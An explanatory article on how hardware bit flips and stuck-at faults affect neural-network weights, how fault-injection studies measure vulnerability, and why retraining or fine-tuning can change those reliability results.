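# Why neural network reliability results do not carry over between models, and how weight updates change measured vulnerability to hardware faults

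## Hardware faults, fault injection and what a reliability figure measures

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long table of numbers, called weights. These are stored in memory chips, where a stray particle or a worn circuit can change one of them without anyone noticing. Engineers who build networks into cars, aircraft or medical devices want to know how often such a change would lead to a wrong output. They usually find out by corrupting the weights on purpose and counting the wrong outputs that result. In this field, reliability means how a network behaves under hardware faults, while accuracy means the share of correct answers it gives on fault-free hardware.

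The count describes the network that the engineers tested. Suppose a carmaker measures how well its pedestrian detector tolerates hardware faults, then retrains it on footage from winter roads and sends the new weights to its cars. The chip and the network design are the same, and accuracy may be slightly better, but the old result may no longer hold. Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, discussed a self-driving car whose network is retrained and redeployed, and warned that treating its fault tolerance as unchanged may be "an inaccurate and even dangerous assumption". Whether they are right depends partly on what the original test measured.

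### Weights, activations and faults

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. In an image classifier the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. Fine-tuning does the same but starts from weights that are already trained, and usually uses new data and smaller adjustments. The weights stay fixed during inference, when the network is in use. Both training and fine-tuning can change almost every stored weight without changing the layer structure.

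The literature review *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024) lists radiation, ageing and running a chip at too low a voltage among the causes of hardware faults. A soft error is a temporary fault, often due to radiation, that corrupts data without damaging the chip. Its simplest form is the bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Permanent faults come from physical damage, and engineers usually model them as "stuck-at" faults, in which a memory cell returns the same value whatever the computer writes to it. Writing a new value corrects a flipped bit but not a stuck one. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), the bit-flip and stuck-at models no longer cover all the ways very small transistors fail, though most studies of neural networks still rely on them.

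The effect of a fault depends heavily on whether it hits a weight or an activation. The network uses the same weights for every image, so a flipped bit in a weight keeps doing harm until the system reloads the correct value. An activation lasts only until the next image overwrites it. *Ares*, a 2018 paper on a fault-injection framework of the same name, reports that activations were up to 50 times more resilient than weights in its experiments. However, many systems keep their weights in memory with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a small number of flips. Weight faults therefore matter most on hardware that lacks this protection, or where more bits flip than the code can repair. The 2024 review excludes studies that deal only with weights in memory protected this way.

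### One injection, step by step

Fault injection starts from a fault model, a stated assumption about which faults occur, where and how often. A common one is that a single random bit flips in a single random weight. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this model in a typical software campaign, which needs no special hardware.

The program first runs the test images through the intact network and records its predictions. This fault-free reference is called the "golden" run. The program then chooses a site, such as the thirtieth bit of a weight in the fourth layer, and flips that bit. Depending on the bit, the weight may change by less than a millionth of its value or by dozens of orders of magnitude. The program runs the same images again and compares the new predictions with the reference. It then restores the original bit and repeats the test at another site. Otherwise the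 faults would accumulate, and the thousandth trial would measure a network with a thousand faults.

Injecting a fault into an activation is more awkward. The value exists only while the network is processing a particular image, so the program has to interrupt the network after the chosen layer, flip the bit and let the remaining layers finish. A single corrupted weight can be tried on the whole test set, but an activation fault is specific to one image and one place in the network, and a fault in the same place may be harmless for one image and harmful for another.

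Studies differ in what they count as a failure. Bires and colleagues count one when the top prediction differs from the fault-free one, while other researchers check the faulty prediction against the true label. The two counts can differ because no network is always right. If a network already mistakes a lorry for a bus, a fault that turns the answer into "car" changes the prediction, but the answer is still wrong. Occasionally a fault corrects a mistake.

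Software fault-injection campaigns are cheap and do not depend on a particular chip, but that independence is also a weakness. *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment*, by Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, rates them as less precise than simulations of the actual circuit or tests in a particle beam. One reason is that physical faults are not equally likely to affect every place in the software. *Thales* (2022) tries to model those probabilities for specialised neural-network chips, and concludes that temporary faults reduce accuracy far more than existing metrics suggested.

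### What the metrics count

"Measured vulnerability" means any measure of how much injected faults harm a network, given a fault model and a metric. Four metrics are common in the literature, and they are not interchangeable.

The first is the rate of silent data corruption (SDC), which is how likely a fault, once it has occurred, is to produce a wrong output without a crash or a warning. Multiplying this rate by how often faults occur gives a failure rate, which engineers express in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation).

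However, the definition of a wrong output varies. Li, Hari and colleagues, in *Understanding error propagation in deep learning neural network (DNN) accelerators and applications*, distinguish a fault that changes the top prediction (SDC-1) from one whose new top prediction was not among the fault-free top five (SDC-5). In slides on object detection for driving, Rech classes a slight shift in the box around a pedestrian as tolerable and a missed pedestrian as critical. Detecting an object that is not there, such as an elephant, makes the car stop unnecessarily.

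These distinctions can change how reliable a network appears. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) injects errors into a graphics processor's instructions to compare an ordinary image classifier with one redesigned to withstand faults. Under one of its two fault models, the redesign reduced critical SDCs, here mispredictions, by a factor of more than 10 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and by a factor of 3.2 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The share of faults that never reached the output did not increase, so counting every altered output, harmful or not, would have shown little of that improvement.

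Hardware designers often want to know instead how unreliable the memory can be before the network suffers, because running a chip at lower voltage saves energy but causes more errors. The bit error rate (BER) is the fraction of stored bits that are flipped. The useful metric for these designers is the tolerable BER, the highest rate at which the loss of accuracy stays within a chosen limit. To find it for six networks, Pyne and colleagues tried 50 rates between one bit in a billion and one in a thousand, averaged 20 trials at each, and took the highest rate at which the classification error rose by less than 0.5% of its fault-free value. Under this strict limit, a network that misclassifies 800 of 10,000 images without faults may make only about four more mistakes.

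The relative accuracy drop (RAD) measures how much harm one particular fault does. It is the accuracy lost, divided by the fault-free accuracy:

RAD = (fault-free accuracy − accuracy with the fault) / fault-free accuracy

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 88% has a RAD of about 0.02. Whoever sets the safety requirement decides whether that drop is acceptable. In their 2023 survey, Ruospo and colleagues use the same two accuracies to show how much the choice of metric matters.

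Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, build the fourth metric on RAD. They call a parameter (a weight or similar trained number) vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits produces a RAD above 0.1, and they report the share of such parameters in the network. They study attackers, who may be able to choose which bit to flip, so the worst bit is the right one to consider. They put the share at 40–50% for a typical network, but a random flip rarely lands on the worst bit. If each vulnerable parameter had one dangerous bit out of 32, a random flip would hit a dangerous bit about 1.5% of the time.

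The ranking of two networks can easily reverse when the metric changes. Suppose that one flip in ten spoils 1% of the predictions in network A, one flip in a thousand spoils half of the predictions in network B, and all other flips are harmless. Averaged over faults and images, A has an SDC rate of 0.1% and B has a rate of 0.05%, so B looks twice as good. But A looks better when judged by RAD, because none of its flips come near a RAD of 0.1, while the harmful flips in B far exceed it.

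The result also depends on the reference point, even within a single metric. Pyne and colleagues compared networks they had trained identically except for the random seed. The tolerable BER at the 0.5% limit differed by at most a factor of four when judged against each network's own fault-free error. It differed by up to a factor of sixteen when judged against one common error level, taken from the least accurate network, because the more accurate networks could lose more accuracy before reaching that level. The second comparison applies to a carmaker with a fixed accuracy requirement.

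### How many injections, and what the interval covers

Testing every possible fault is rarely practical. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each, and every bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes 17,174,144 faults. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues injected all of them and ran 10,000 test images for each fault, which took about 37 days.

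Most researchers inject a random sample instead, a practice known as statistical fault injection. In 2009 Leveugle and colleagues set out how to size the sample for integrated circuits in *Statistical Fault Injection*, and researchers on neural networks have taken over their formula:

n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p (1 − p)))

Here n is the number of injections needed and N is the number of possible faults in the system. The margin of error e is the largest acceptable difference between the estimated and true failure rates, written as a fraction (0.01 for 1%). The constant t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. The probability that a fault causes a failure, p, is unknown before the campaign, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which maximizes p(1 − p) and therefore n.

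When N is very large, the formula reduces to t² p(1 − p) / e². For a 1% margin of error at 95% confidence, this gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 9,604 injections. The number of injections therefore barely depends on the size of the network. At 99% confidence, Ruospo and colleagues needed 16,625 injections for the 17 million possible faults in ResNet-20 and 16,639 for the 141 million in MobileNetV2, a larger network.

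A margin of 1% may still be far too wide. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.16% with a margin of 5%. The true rate could lie anywhere from zero to 5.16%, which is no use in a safety argument. Tightening the margin from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of injections by a hundred, to 960,400 for a very large N. However, the cautious p overstates how many injections are needed when failures are rare. If 9,604 injections produced a failure rate of 0.16%, the margin achieved would be about 0.08 percentage points, rather than 1. Sampling methods that need fewer injections take advantage of this difference.

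The formula also depends on conditions that are easy to break. Each trial must have two possible outcomes, failure or no failure, so the formula does not directly give the number of trials needed to estimate an average accuracy loss or a tolerable BER. Trials must also be independent and have the same chance of failure. Random draws from the complete list of faults all have the same chance of picking a harmful one, but this no longer holds when someone splits the results by layer or bit position, because some layers and bits are much more sensitive than others. Only 27 of the 16,625 injections for ResNet-20 fell in the first layer, whereas a 1% margin of error for that layer alone would have required 10,389.

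N counts the possible faults in one system with one set of weights, and engineers draw their sample from those faults. A 95% confidence level means that if they repeated the campaign many times on the same network and test images, about 95% of their intervals would contain that network's true failure rate. Retraining produces a different network with its own set of possible faults. There may be just as many, but flipping a given bit now changes a different number. The formula doesn't limit how much the share of harmful faults can change after retraining, so the change may be larger or smaller than the old margin of error.

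The 37-day campaign on ResNet-20 has no sampling error for the weights that Ruospo and colleagues tested, but it does not show how a second ResNet-20, trained from another random start, would score. Estimating that requires training several networks and injecting faults into each. More injections into the same network would not help, because the sample would still contain only one network.

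## Why the effect of a bit flip depends on the trained weights

After retraining, flipping the same bit of the same weight may change the weight by more than before, or in the opposite direction, because the change depends on how the computer stores the weight's new value. The change may also affect the rest of the network more or less strongly, because that effect depends on how the network combines the weight with other numbers.

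### Floating-point weights

Engineers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), which work like scientific notation in base two. The format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, as *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) sets out. The fraction bits encode the mantissa, a number between 1 and 2, and the exponent bits encode the power of two that multiplies it:

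weight = ± mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

Counting from the right and starting at zero, bits 0 to 22 hold the fraction, bits 23 to 30 the exponent and bit 31 the sign. Flipping the sign bit negates the weight, and flipping a fraction bit changes the weight by at most half its value. Flipping an exponent bit can do far more damage, because it multiplies the weight by some factor if the bit was 0 and divides the weight by that factor if the bit was 1. The factor is 2 for bit 23, 4 for bit 24, 16 for bit 25 and 256 for bit 26, and it keeps squaring with each bit until it reaches 2^128 at bit 30.

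Suppose that an update moves a weight from 0.499 to 0.501, and that the same fault hits bit 24 before and after:

| Weight | Exponent bits | Exponent bits after the flip | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 = 1.996 × 2^−2 | 01111101 | 01111111 | 1.996 |
| 0.501 = 1.002 × 2^−1 | 01111110 | 01111100 | about 0.125 |

The update of 0.002 would hardly affect the fault-free network, but it reverses the direction of the fault's effect. Flipping bit 24 adds about 1.5 to the weight before the update and subtracts about 0.38 after it, because the update moves the weight across 0.5, a power of two, and so changes its exponent. A much larger update, from 0.3 to 0.4, does not change the exponent, and flipping bit 24 quadruples the weight both before and after it.

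Some faults barely depend on training. Bit 30 is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so flipping it is nearly always disastrous. The flip turns 0.1, the example used in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024), into about 3.4 × 10^37, and it turns 1.0 into infinity. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh found only two weights outside the range −2 to 2 in four widely used image classifiers, so retraining is unlikely to make bit 30 safe. If a weight does reach 2, flipping bit 30 shrinks it almost to zero, but bits 27 to 29 have changed from 1 to 0, and flipping any of them turns 2.0 into at least 131,072.

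Injection experiments show the same asymmetry. In their 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues report that flips in the high exponent bits were the most likely to change a prediction, and that flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. Bires and colleagues injected 65,536 faults at each of bits 30 and 27 in the activations of ResNet8, a small image classifier. At each position, accuracy hardly changed for some original values and fell sharply for others, so their method samples faults by value.

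### Integer weights

Many chips run networks on 8-bit integers, which take less memory and energy. Quantisation, the conversion to integers, expresses each weight as a whole number of equal steps, and the size of a step is the quantisation scale. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, describe a common rule that fits the scale to the largest weight, ignoring its sign:

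scale = max|W| / 127

W is the tensor, the block of weights that share a scale, which is often one layer. The usual encoding for negative integers, two's complement, gives the eight bits the values −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the sign bit therefore moves any weight by 128 steps, whatever its value. (In sign-magnitude encoding, the same flip would turn w into −w.)

A sign-bit flip shifts a weight by 128 steps, which is about 1.01 when the largest weight in the tensor is 1.0. If an update raises the largest weight to 1.5, the shift grows to about 1.51 for every weight in the tensor, even those the update did not change. For example, before the update the chip stores a weight of 0.10 as 13 steps, and a sign-bit flip turns it into −115 steps, or about −0.91. After the update the steps are larger, so the chip stores the same weight as 8 steps, and the flip turns it into −120 steps,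 or about −1.42. The update also changes the effect of flipping lower bits. The third bit from the right is 1 in 13 but 0 in 8, so flipping it lowers the weight before the update and raises it afterwards.

The harm one large weight can do depends on how many other weights share its scale. Stutz and colleagues trained one network with a single scale for all layers and another with a scale for each layer. Their fault-free errors on CIFAR-10 were similar, at 4.63% and 4.36%. With 0.05% of the bits flipped, the error was 86.01% for the network with a single scale and 5.51% for the one with a scale per layer. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses language models with a separate scale for each output of a layer. An unusually large weight then increases the change a bit flip causes only in the weights that feed the same output.

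### From a changed weight to a changed prediction

Whether a fault changes a prediction also depends on how close the decision was. The decision margin, m, is the score of the winning class minus the score of the runner-up, and the prediction changes when m falls below zero. If a fault changes a weight w by a small amount d, the margin changes by about d times ∂m/∂w, the derivative of the margin with respect to that weight. The fault threatens the prediction if it lowers the margin by more than m:

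−d × ∂m/∂w > m

For the weight of 0.499, suppose that the margin m is 2 and the derivative is −1.5. Flipping bit 24 adds 1.497 to the weight, which lowers the margin by about 2.25, so the prediction probably changes. After the update to 0.501, the same flip subtracts about 0.38 from the weight, which raises the margin by about 0.56. If the derivative were +1.5, neither flip would change the prediction.

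Training changes the margin directly, because it raises the score of the right class above the others. It also changes the derivative. For a last-layer weight that feeds the winner or the runner-up, the derivative is the activation that the weight multiplies, with a plus or minus sign. For a weight in an earlier layer, the derivative also depends on the later weights along the paths to the output. Engineers sometimes freeze the early layers during fine-tuning and adjust only the later ones. A bit flip then changes a frozen weight by the same amount as before, but the flip's effect on the output can still change.

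In the last layer the condition is exact, because each score is a simple sum. A fault in a weight that feeds a wrong class is harmless if it changes the weight by less than the gap between the correct and wrong classes' scores, divided by the activation that the weight multiplies. In *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019) applied this condition to a small network that reproduces a lookup table from AES, a standard encryption method. They derived similar conditions for the other parameters and looked for a network that met them, using a training penalty on large weights.

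Their standard network gave a wrong output in 6,978 of about 264 million combinations of fault and input, or 0.00264%. All but 168 of these failures came from weights in the last layer. A network of the same design trained with the penalty failed in 0.0000121% of combinations, about 200 times less often. They accepted only networks that reproduced the table perfectly, so testing on fault-free hardware could not have distinguished the two.

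A larger margin does not by itself make a network safer. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles the margin m, but it also doubles the derivative of m with respect to every weight in earlier layers. If the quantisation scale doubles with the weights, a bit flip in the last layer also changes a weight by twice as much, so every fault remains as dangerous as before.

How training produces the margin matters more. Stutz and colleagues compared ordinary training with label smoothing, which asks the network for 90% confidence in the right class instead of 100%. When they limited the weights to between −0.15 and 0.15, label smoothing raised the error at a bit error rate of 1% from 13.08% to 29.40%, although the fault-free error rose only from 4.42% to 4.67%. They argue that a network with small weights can reach high confidence only if many weights contribute, so that no single weight matters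 much. However, when they tightened the limit to 0.05, the errors at the same bit error rate were almost equal, at 7.18% and 7.30%.

The derivatives take little compute because a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives them for all the weights at once. *HASHTAG* (2021) uses a similar estimate to find the layers most exposed to attack. But the estimate holds only for small changes, and bit flips often cause large ones. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), a follow-up to the work of Stutz and colleagues, compares flips with ordinary rounding to 8-bit integers. Rounding gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.6 decibels, which means that the sum of the squared weights is about 2,300 times the sum of the squared errors. With 1% of the bits flipped, the ratio is −0.65 decibels, so the error is larger than the weights by the same measure.

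The estimate can fail when a neuron is switched off. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative sums with zero. If a neuron's sum is −0.5 and the weight multiplies an input of 1, the output stays at zero when the weight changes slightly, so the derivative and the estimated harm are both zero. But a bit flip that adds 1.5 to the weight raises the sum to 1, and the output rises from zero to 1. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) names ReLU as a case where this kind of approximation fails, and warns that certifying fault tolerance would require precise bounds on the approximation's error. Fault injection is therefore still necessary, though the derivative can help to choose which faults to inject.

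### How faults disappear on the way to the output

ReLU also hides many faults. If a neuron's sum is −3 and a fault adds 2, the output is still zero. If retraining has moved the sum to −1, the same fault changes the output to 1. ReLU protects mainly against decreases. When the sum is positive, it passes on an increase of any size in full, but a decrease can at most reduce the output to zero. This may partly explain why flips that enlarge a value do more damage than flips that shrink it.

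Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image, has a similar bias. In a region with the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, a fault that raises 0.4 to 0.7 has no effect, but one that raises it to 7 replaces the output. Average pooling passes on every error, divided by the number of values in the region. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the spread of large errors to most operations in a network being monotonic, meaning that a larger input never produces a smaller output. A very large value therefore tends to stay large, and it distorts the results of every later layer that uses it.

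Binarised networks, whose weights are all −1 or +1, make this kind of masking easy to count. If the inputs are also −1 or +1, every flip changes a neuron's sum by 2. *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) measures how many flips a neuron tolerates on a given input before its output changes sign. A neuron with a sum of 7 and a threshold of zero tolerates any three flips, but a fourth may reduce the sum to −1. Because every flip changes the sum by the same amount, retraining can alter a flip's effect only by changing the sums and how later layers use them.

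Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, can either contain a fault or spread it. Li and colleagues found that one type, local response normalisation, reduced the effect of large errors in two image classifiers, AlexNet and CaffeNet. But a corrupted value can distort the statistics used for rescaling, and so change values that the fault did not directly affect. For this reason, *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* proposes cutting off large values before normalisation instead of after it.

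The source of those statistics can greatly affect how much error bit flips cause. Batch normalisation normally uses averages collected during training, whereas group normalisation calculates them for each input. When Stutz and colleagues flipped 0.5% of the bits, the error was 52.52% with batch normalisation and 11.28% with group normalisation, although the batch version was slightly more accurate without faults. When they let the batch version calculate its averages from the faulty activations, its error fell to 9.63%, because the stored averages came from a fault-free network and no longer fitted the faulty one. Retraining replaces these averages along with the weights.

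### The same outputs with different vulnerability

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in their vulnerability to bit flips. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. An engineer can therefore multiply one layer's weights and biases by a and the next layer's weights by 1/a without changing the network's outputs, apart from rounding.

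Now suppose that the chip stores both layers in a fixed-point format whose step is always 1/64. A sign-bit flip changes any 8-bit weight by 128 steps, or 2. With a = 2, the next layer halves the effect of a flip in the first layer, because its weights are half as large. A flip in the next layer has twice the effect it had before, because the activations it multiplies are twice as large. The rescaling doesn't change the fault-free network's accuracy or margins. Rescaling also matters in floating point, where doubling 0.3 to 0.6 changes bit 24 from 0 to 1, so flipping that bit divides the weight by four instead of multiplying it by four.

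Fuengfusin and Tamukoh protected networks from bit flips by scaling up the weights before storing them. Their 8-bit format covers the range from −2 to 1.984, but the weights in most layers fill only a small part of it. They multiplied each layer's weights by a constant c that raised the largest to 1.97, stored the results, injected the faults, and divided by c after reading the weights back. The division restores the original weights and divides every error by c.

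They tested the method on ResNet50, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its fault-free accuracy in this format was 72.26%. At a BER of 0.0001, accuracy averaged 14.38% over ten trials in the baseline and 68.80% with scaling. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the results label the baseline t = 1.0, where t is the largest weight after scaling. Taken literally, the label means the baseline weights were already scaled so that the largest was 1. Elsewhere in the paper, the baseline is a network with no scaling. In either case, the baseline and the scaled version came from the same original network and differed only in the stored numbers.

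Scaling also worked in FP32, for much the same reason, but only under the assumption that bit 30 never flips. It raised ResNet50's accuracy from 4.83% to 53.78% at a BER of 0.001. While bit 30 remains 0, no other flip can raise a stored weight to 2 or more, so no faulty weight can exceed 2/c after division by c. Accuracy fell sharply in all the formats once the scaled weights went beyond the range.

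The advantage disappears when the step size scales with the weights. Stutz and colleagues shrank all the weights of a trained network to the range of another network, which they had trained with a weight limit of 0.25. They had set up the normalisation layers so that shrinking the weights would not affect the outputs. At a BER of 1%, the error was 35.25% before the change and 35.28% after it, while the network trained with the limit had an error of 16.09%. The overall size of the weights therefore makes little difference under this kind of quantisation. If an update enlarges all the weights in a layer by half, the jumps grow in proportion and their effect changes little. But if it enlarges only the largest weight, as in the example with 1.0 and 1.5, the jumps grow relative to all the other weights.

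Liu and Chen injected random bit flips into the stored weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of 0.0003. In 26 of 500 trials, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442. Most of the other trials stayed close to normal. They traced representative failures to single bits in weights that multiplied the same activation. That activation reached about 6, while the activations around it were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. The error in a layer's output equals the change in the weight times the activation, so the same flip caused about 30 times as much error there as in a neighbouring weight.

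Liu and Chen then applied opposite rotations to the activations and the weights. If X holds the activations, W the weights and Q a rotation, then XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), so the layer computes the same result in exact arithmetic. The rotation spreads a large activation over many positions. If it spread the activation evenly over 1,024 positions, each would hold 1/32 of the original value. Liu and Chen saw no catastrophic failures in tests of 1,000 random trials, which puts the failure rate in those tests below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The rotated weights were still rounded to integers, so the two versions were not identical. But the rotation involved no retraining, and the improvement came from changing how the model stored and combined its numbers.

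### What the theory of numerical precision predicts

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, try to explain vulnerability without reference to a particular set of trained weights. They argue that earlier mathematical models assume tiny errors and so cannot describe bit flips, and they calculate the average effect of flips of any size. For a neuron with B-bit integer weights w, inputs x and a BER of p, the expected squared error in its sum is:

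p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σx² + p² × (Σx(1 + 2w))²

For 8-bit weights, (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845, and the sign bit accounts for three quarters of it. The weights appear only in the p² term, which is usually negligible at low error rates. This supports the view of Bacellar and colleagues that vulnerability depends largely on the number format and the network's design.

However, the formula gives the error in integer steps. Converting it to real units requires multiplying by the square of the quantisation scale, which depends on the largest trained weight. Raising that weight from 1.0 to 1.5 multiplies the expected squared error by 2.25. The inputs x also depend on training, because every layer after the first receives them from earlier trained layers. The formula predicts how far a sum will drift, but not whether the drift will exceed the margin.

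Floating-point weights have no such simple formula. The expected error depends on each weight's exponent bits, and most of it comes from rare, enormous changes in value. Bacellar and colleagues therefore rank floating point as the most fragile format and binary weights as the most robust of the conventional ones. Integers with a shared scale fall in between, because a flip in the scale corrupts the whole layer. But in a layer with 100,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, only about one random flip in 20,000 would hit the scale or the offset.

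The theory assumes that every bit flips independently and with the same probability, so it doesn't cover faults that hit neighbouring bits together. The floating-point calculation also leaves out flips that produce infinity or an invalid number, although these are among the most harmful.

Bacellar and colleagues tested their predictions on small networks for classifying images, recognizing spoken keywords and detecting abnormal sounds, with about 100 trials at each error rate. Accuracy in FP32 and the 16-bit format FP16 collapsed at a BER of around 0.00001, while binary networks remained usable up to about 0.001. The ranking of formats matched the theory, but another comparison is less convincing. On images of handwritten digits at a BER of 0.00001, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. The researchers attribute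 the loss to errors that add up as a neuron receives more inputs. But the larger network also has 16 times as many weights, and therefore more flips, which alone could explain much of the result. If each image has the usual 784 pixels, bit 30 would flip in an average of about eight weights per trial on the larger network, and in about one weight every two trials on the smaller.

In a simplified model of how errors build up with depth, each layer multiplies the squared error from the previous layer by the same factor, λ², and adds the same amount of new squared error. If λ² is 0.5, the total squared error after ten layers is about twice what one layer adds. If λ² is 1.5, it is about 113 times as large. In practice, λ differs between layers and depends on the trained weights, so retraining can change whether a network dampens or amplifies errors, even if its depth and number format stay the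 same.

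## Fault-injection comparisons between different networks

Since 2017, several groups have injected the same faults into different networks and compared the damage. A few findings recur in almost every study, such as the danger of flipping a high exponent bit. Other findings, including which designs and layers are most fragile, vary between studies and sometimes within one.

### Tolerable error rates and network size

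The best-known early figures come from *Ares*, which flipped random bits across all the weights of six networks, ranging from small classifiers of handwritten digits to VGG16 and ResNet50, two large ImageNet classifiers. *Ares* stored every weight in the same 16-bit fixed-point format. The highest bit error rate (BER) that caused no loss of accuracy was 1,500 times as high for LeNetCNN, one of the digit classifiers, as for VGG16.

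Much of that gap comes from size. Multiplying each network's tolerable BER by the number of bits it stores gives the number of flips it survived:

| Network | Weights | Stored bits | Tolerable BER | Flips at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 135 million | 2.16 billion | 4 × 10^−9 | about 9 |
| LeNetCNN | 0.6 million | 9.6 million | 6 × 10^−6 | about 58 |

Measured in bit flips, the gap between the networks is less than a factor of seven, and part of that may reflect VGG16's harder task of choosing among 1,000 classes rather than LeNetCNN's ten. The factor of 1,500 is still the right number for choosing memory, because memory of a given quality will put about 225 times as many flips into VGG16 as into LeNetCNN. It does not mean that VGG16's individual weights are 1,500 times as fragile.

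The comparison also depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. *Ares* injected faults into one group of layers at a time and found that, as the BER rose past the zero-loss point, accuracy fell most gradually in VGG16 and most abruptly in ResNet50. The gap in fault tolerance between these two networks would therefore be different for a designer who can accept a 10% rise in errors than for one who can accept none.

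### Rankings that change with the format, the fault or the data

Li and colleagues simulated an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks, running four image classifiers in six number formats. They injected 3,000 random bit flips, one at a time, into each of its hardware components. The number format affected the rate of silent data corruption (SDC) more than the network did. The SDC rate was 260 times as high in a 32-bit format with 21 bits for the whole-number part as in one with five. (They call these floating-point formats in their 2025 retrospective, but the bit counts match its two fixed-point formats.) The first format can represent numbers up to about two million and the second only up to 32, so a flip in a high bit does far more damage in the first.

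The number format can also erase a difference between two networks. In FP32, a fault changed the prediction 1.62% of the time in the classifier NiN and 0.38% of the time in AlexNet. In FP16, the rates were 0.28% and 0.32%. AlexNet looked about four times as reliable in FP32, but the difference in FP16 is within the margin of error.

The retrospective also collects results from later studies. One injected faults into the activations of six ImageNet classifiers that used 8-bit integers, and found rates from 0.15% for VGG19 to 0.8% for AlexNet. VGG19 had the lowest rate even though it is a slightly deeper version of VGG16, the most fragile network in *Ares*. The two results don't conflict, because the later study injected one fault per run regardless of network size, whereas *Ares* injected more faults into larger networks and targeted weights instead of activations. Another of the collected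 studies used 32-bit fixed-point numbers and measured a rate of 1.04% for VGG16, about seven times the rate for VGG19, a difference that three extra layers seem unlikely to explain.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues varied the faults more widely in *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications* (2022). They tested 11 programs with the first version of their injector, TensorFI, and 10 with the second. When they flipped a single bit in the weights, SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, was the least resilient. When they flipped one bit in every layer, ResNet was the least resilient, as expected, because it has 50 layers and so received 50 flips, while most of the others have three to eight layers.

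The ranking also changed with the type of fault. SqueezeNet and VGG16 had the highest SDC rates when Narayanan and colleagues flipped many bits in the weights of one layer. When they overwrote weights with random numbers instead, both networks had low rates, and VGG16 stayed below 10% even with 100 weights overwritten. The two fault types test different weaknesses because a bit flip can produce an enormous weight, whereas the random numbers were mostly of moderate size.

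AlexNet's ranking changed the most between the two sets of tests. It had the lowest SDC rate in the first, where it recognised handwritten digits, and one of the highest in the second, where it classified the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the change to the harder dataset. They had also switched to the second version of the injector, so the dataset may not account for the whole change, but another network tested on both datasets with the same version of the injector also showed a large difference. A new dataset requires new training, so in both cases the weights had changed as well as the images.

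One of their programs predicts a steering angle for a car. Counting its failures requires a threshold for how far the angle can deviate, and they tried several between 15 and 120 degrees. A classifier's output stays correct as long as the right class still ranks first, whereas any change in the steering program's output changes the angle. The steering program had the highest SDC rate under single faults, by a margin that depends partly on the threshold.

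### Why 19 classifiers scored almost the same

Hong and colleagues found less variation in their 2019 survey of 19 image classifiers, which had between 20,000 and 138 million parameters. In 18 of them, between 40.5% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, meaning that a single bit flip could produce a RAD above 0.1. In the other classifier, 99.2% of the parameters were vulnerable.

The number format explains most of this stability. All 19 networks stored their weights in FP32, where flipping bit 30 makes almost any trained weight extremely large and few other flips do comparable damage. In the survey's CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet, 1,185,957 parameters were vulnerable and 1,185,964 flips were harmful, so nearly every vulnerable parameter had exactly one harmful bit.

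Whether that flip matters then depends mainly on the weight's sign, because ReLU passes on huge positive sums but sets negative ones to zero. A flip in a positive weight usually produces a value that outweighs all the others, while a flip in a negative weight zeroes one neuron's output, which the network can usually tolerate. (In the first and last layers, negative weights were also vulnerable.) The metric therefore comes close to counting positive weights, which make up about half of the weights in most networks.

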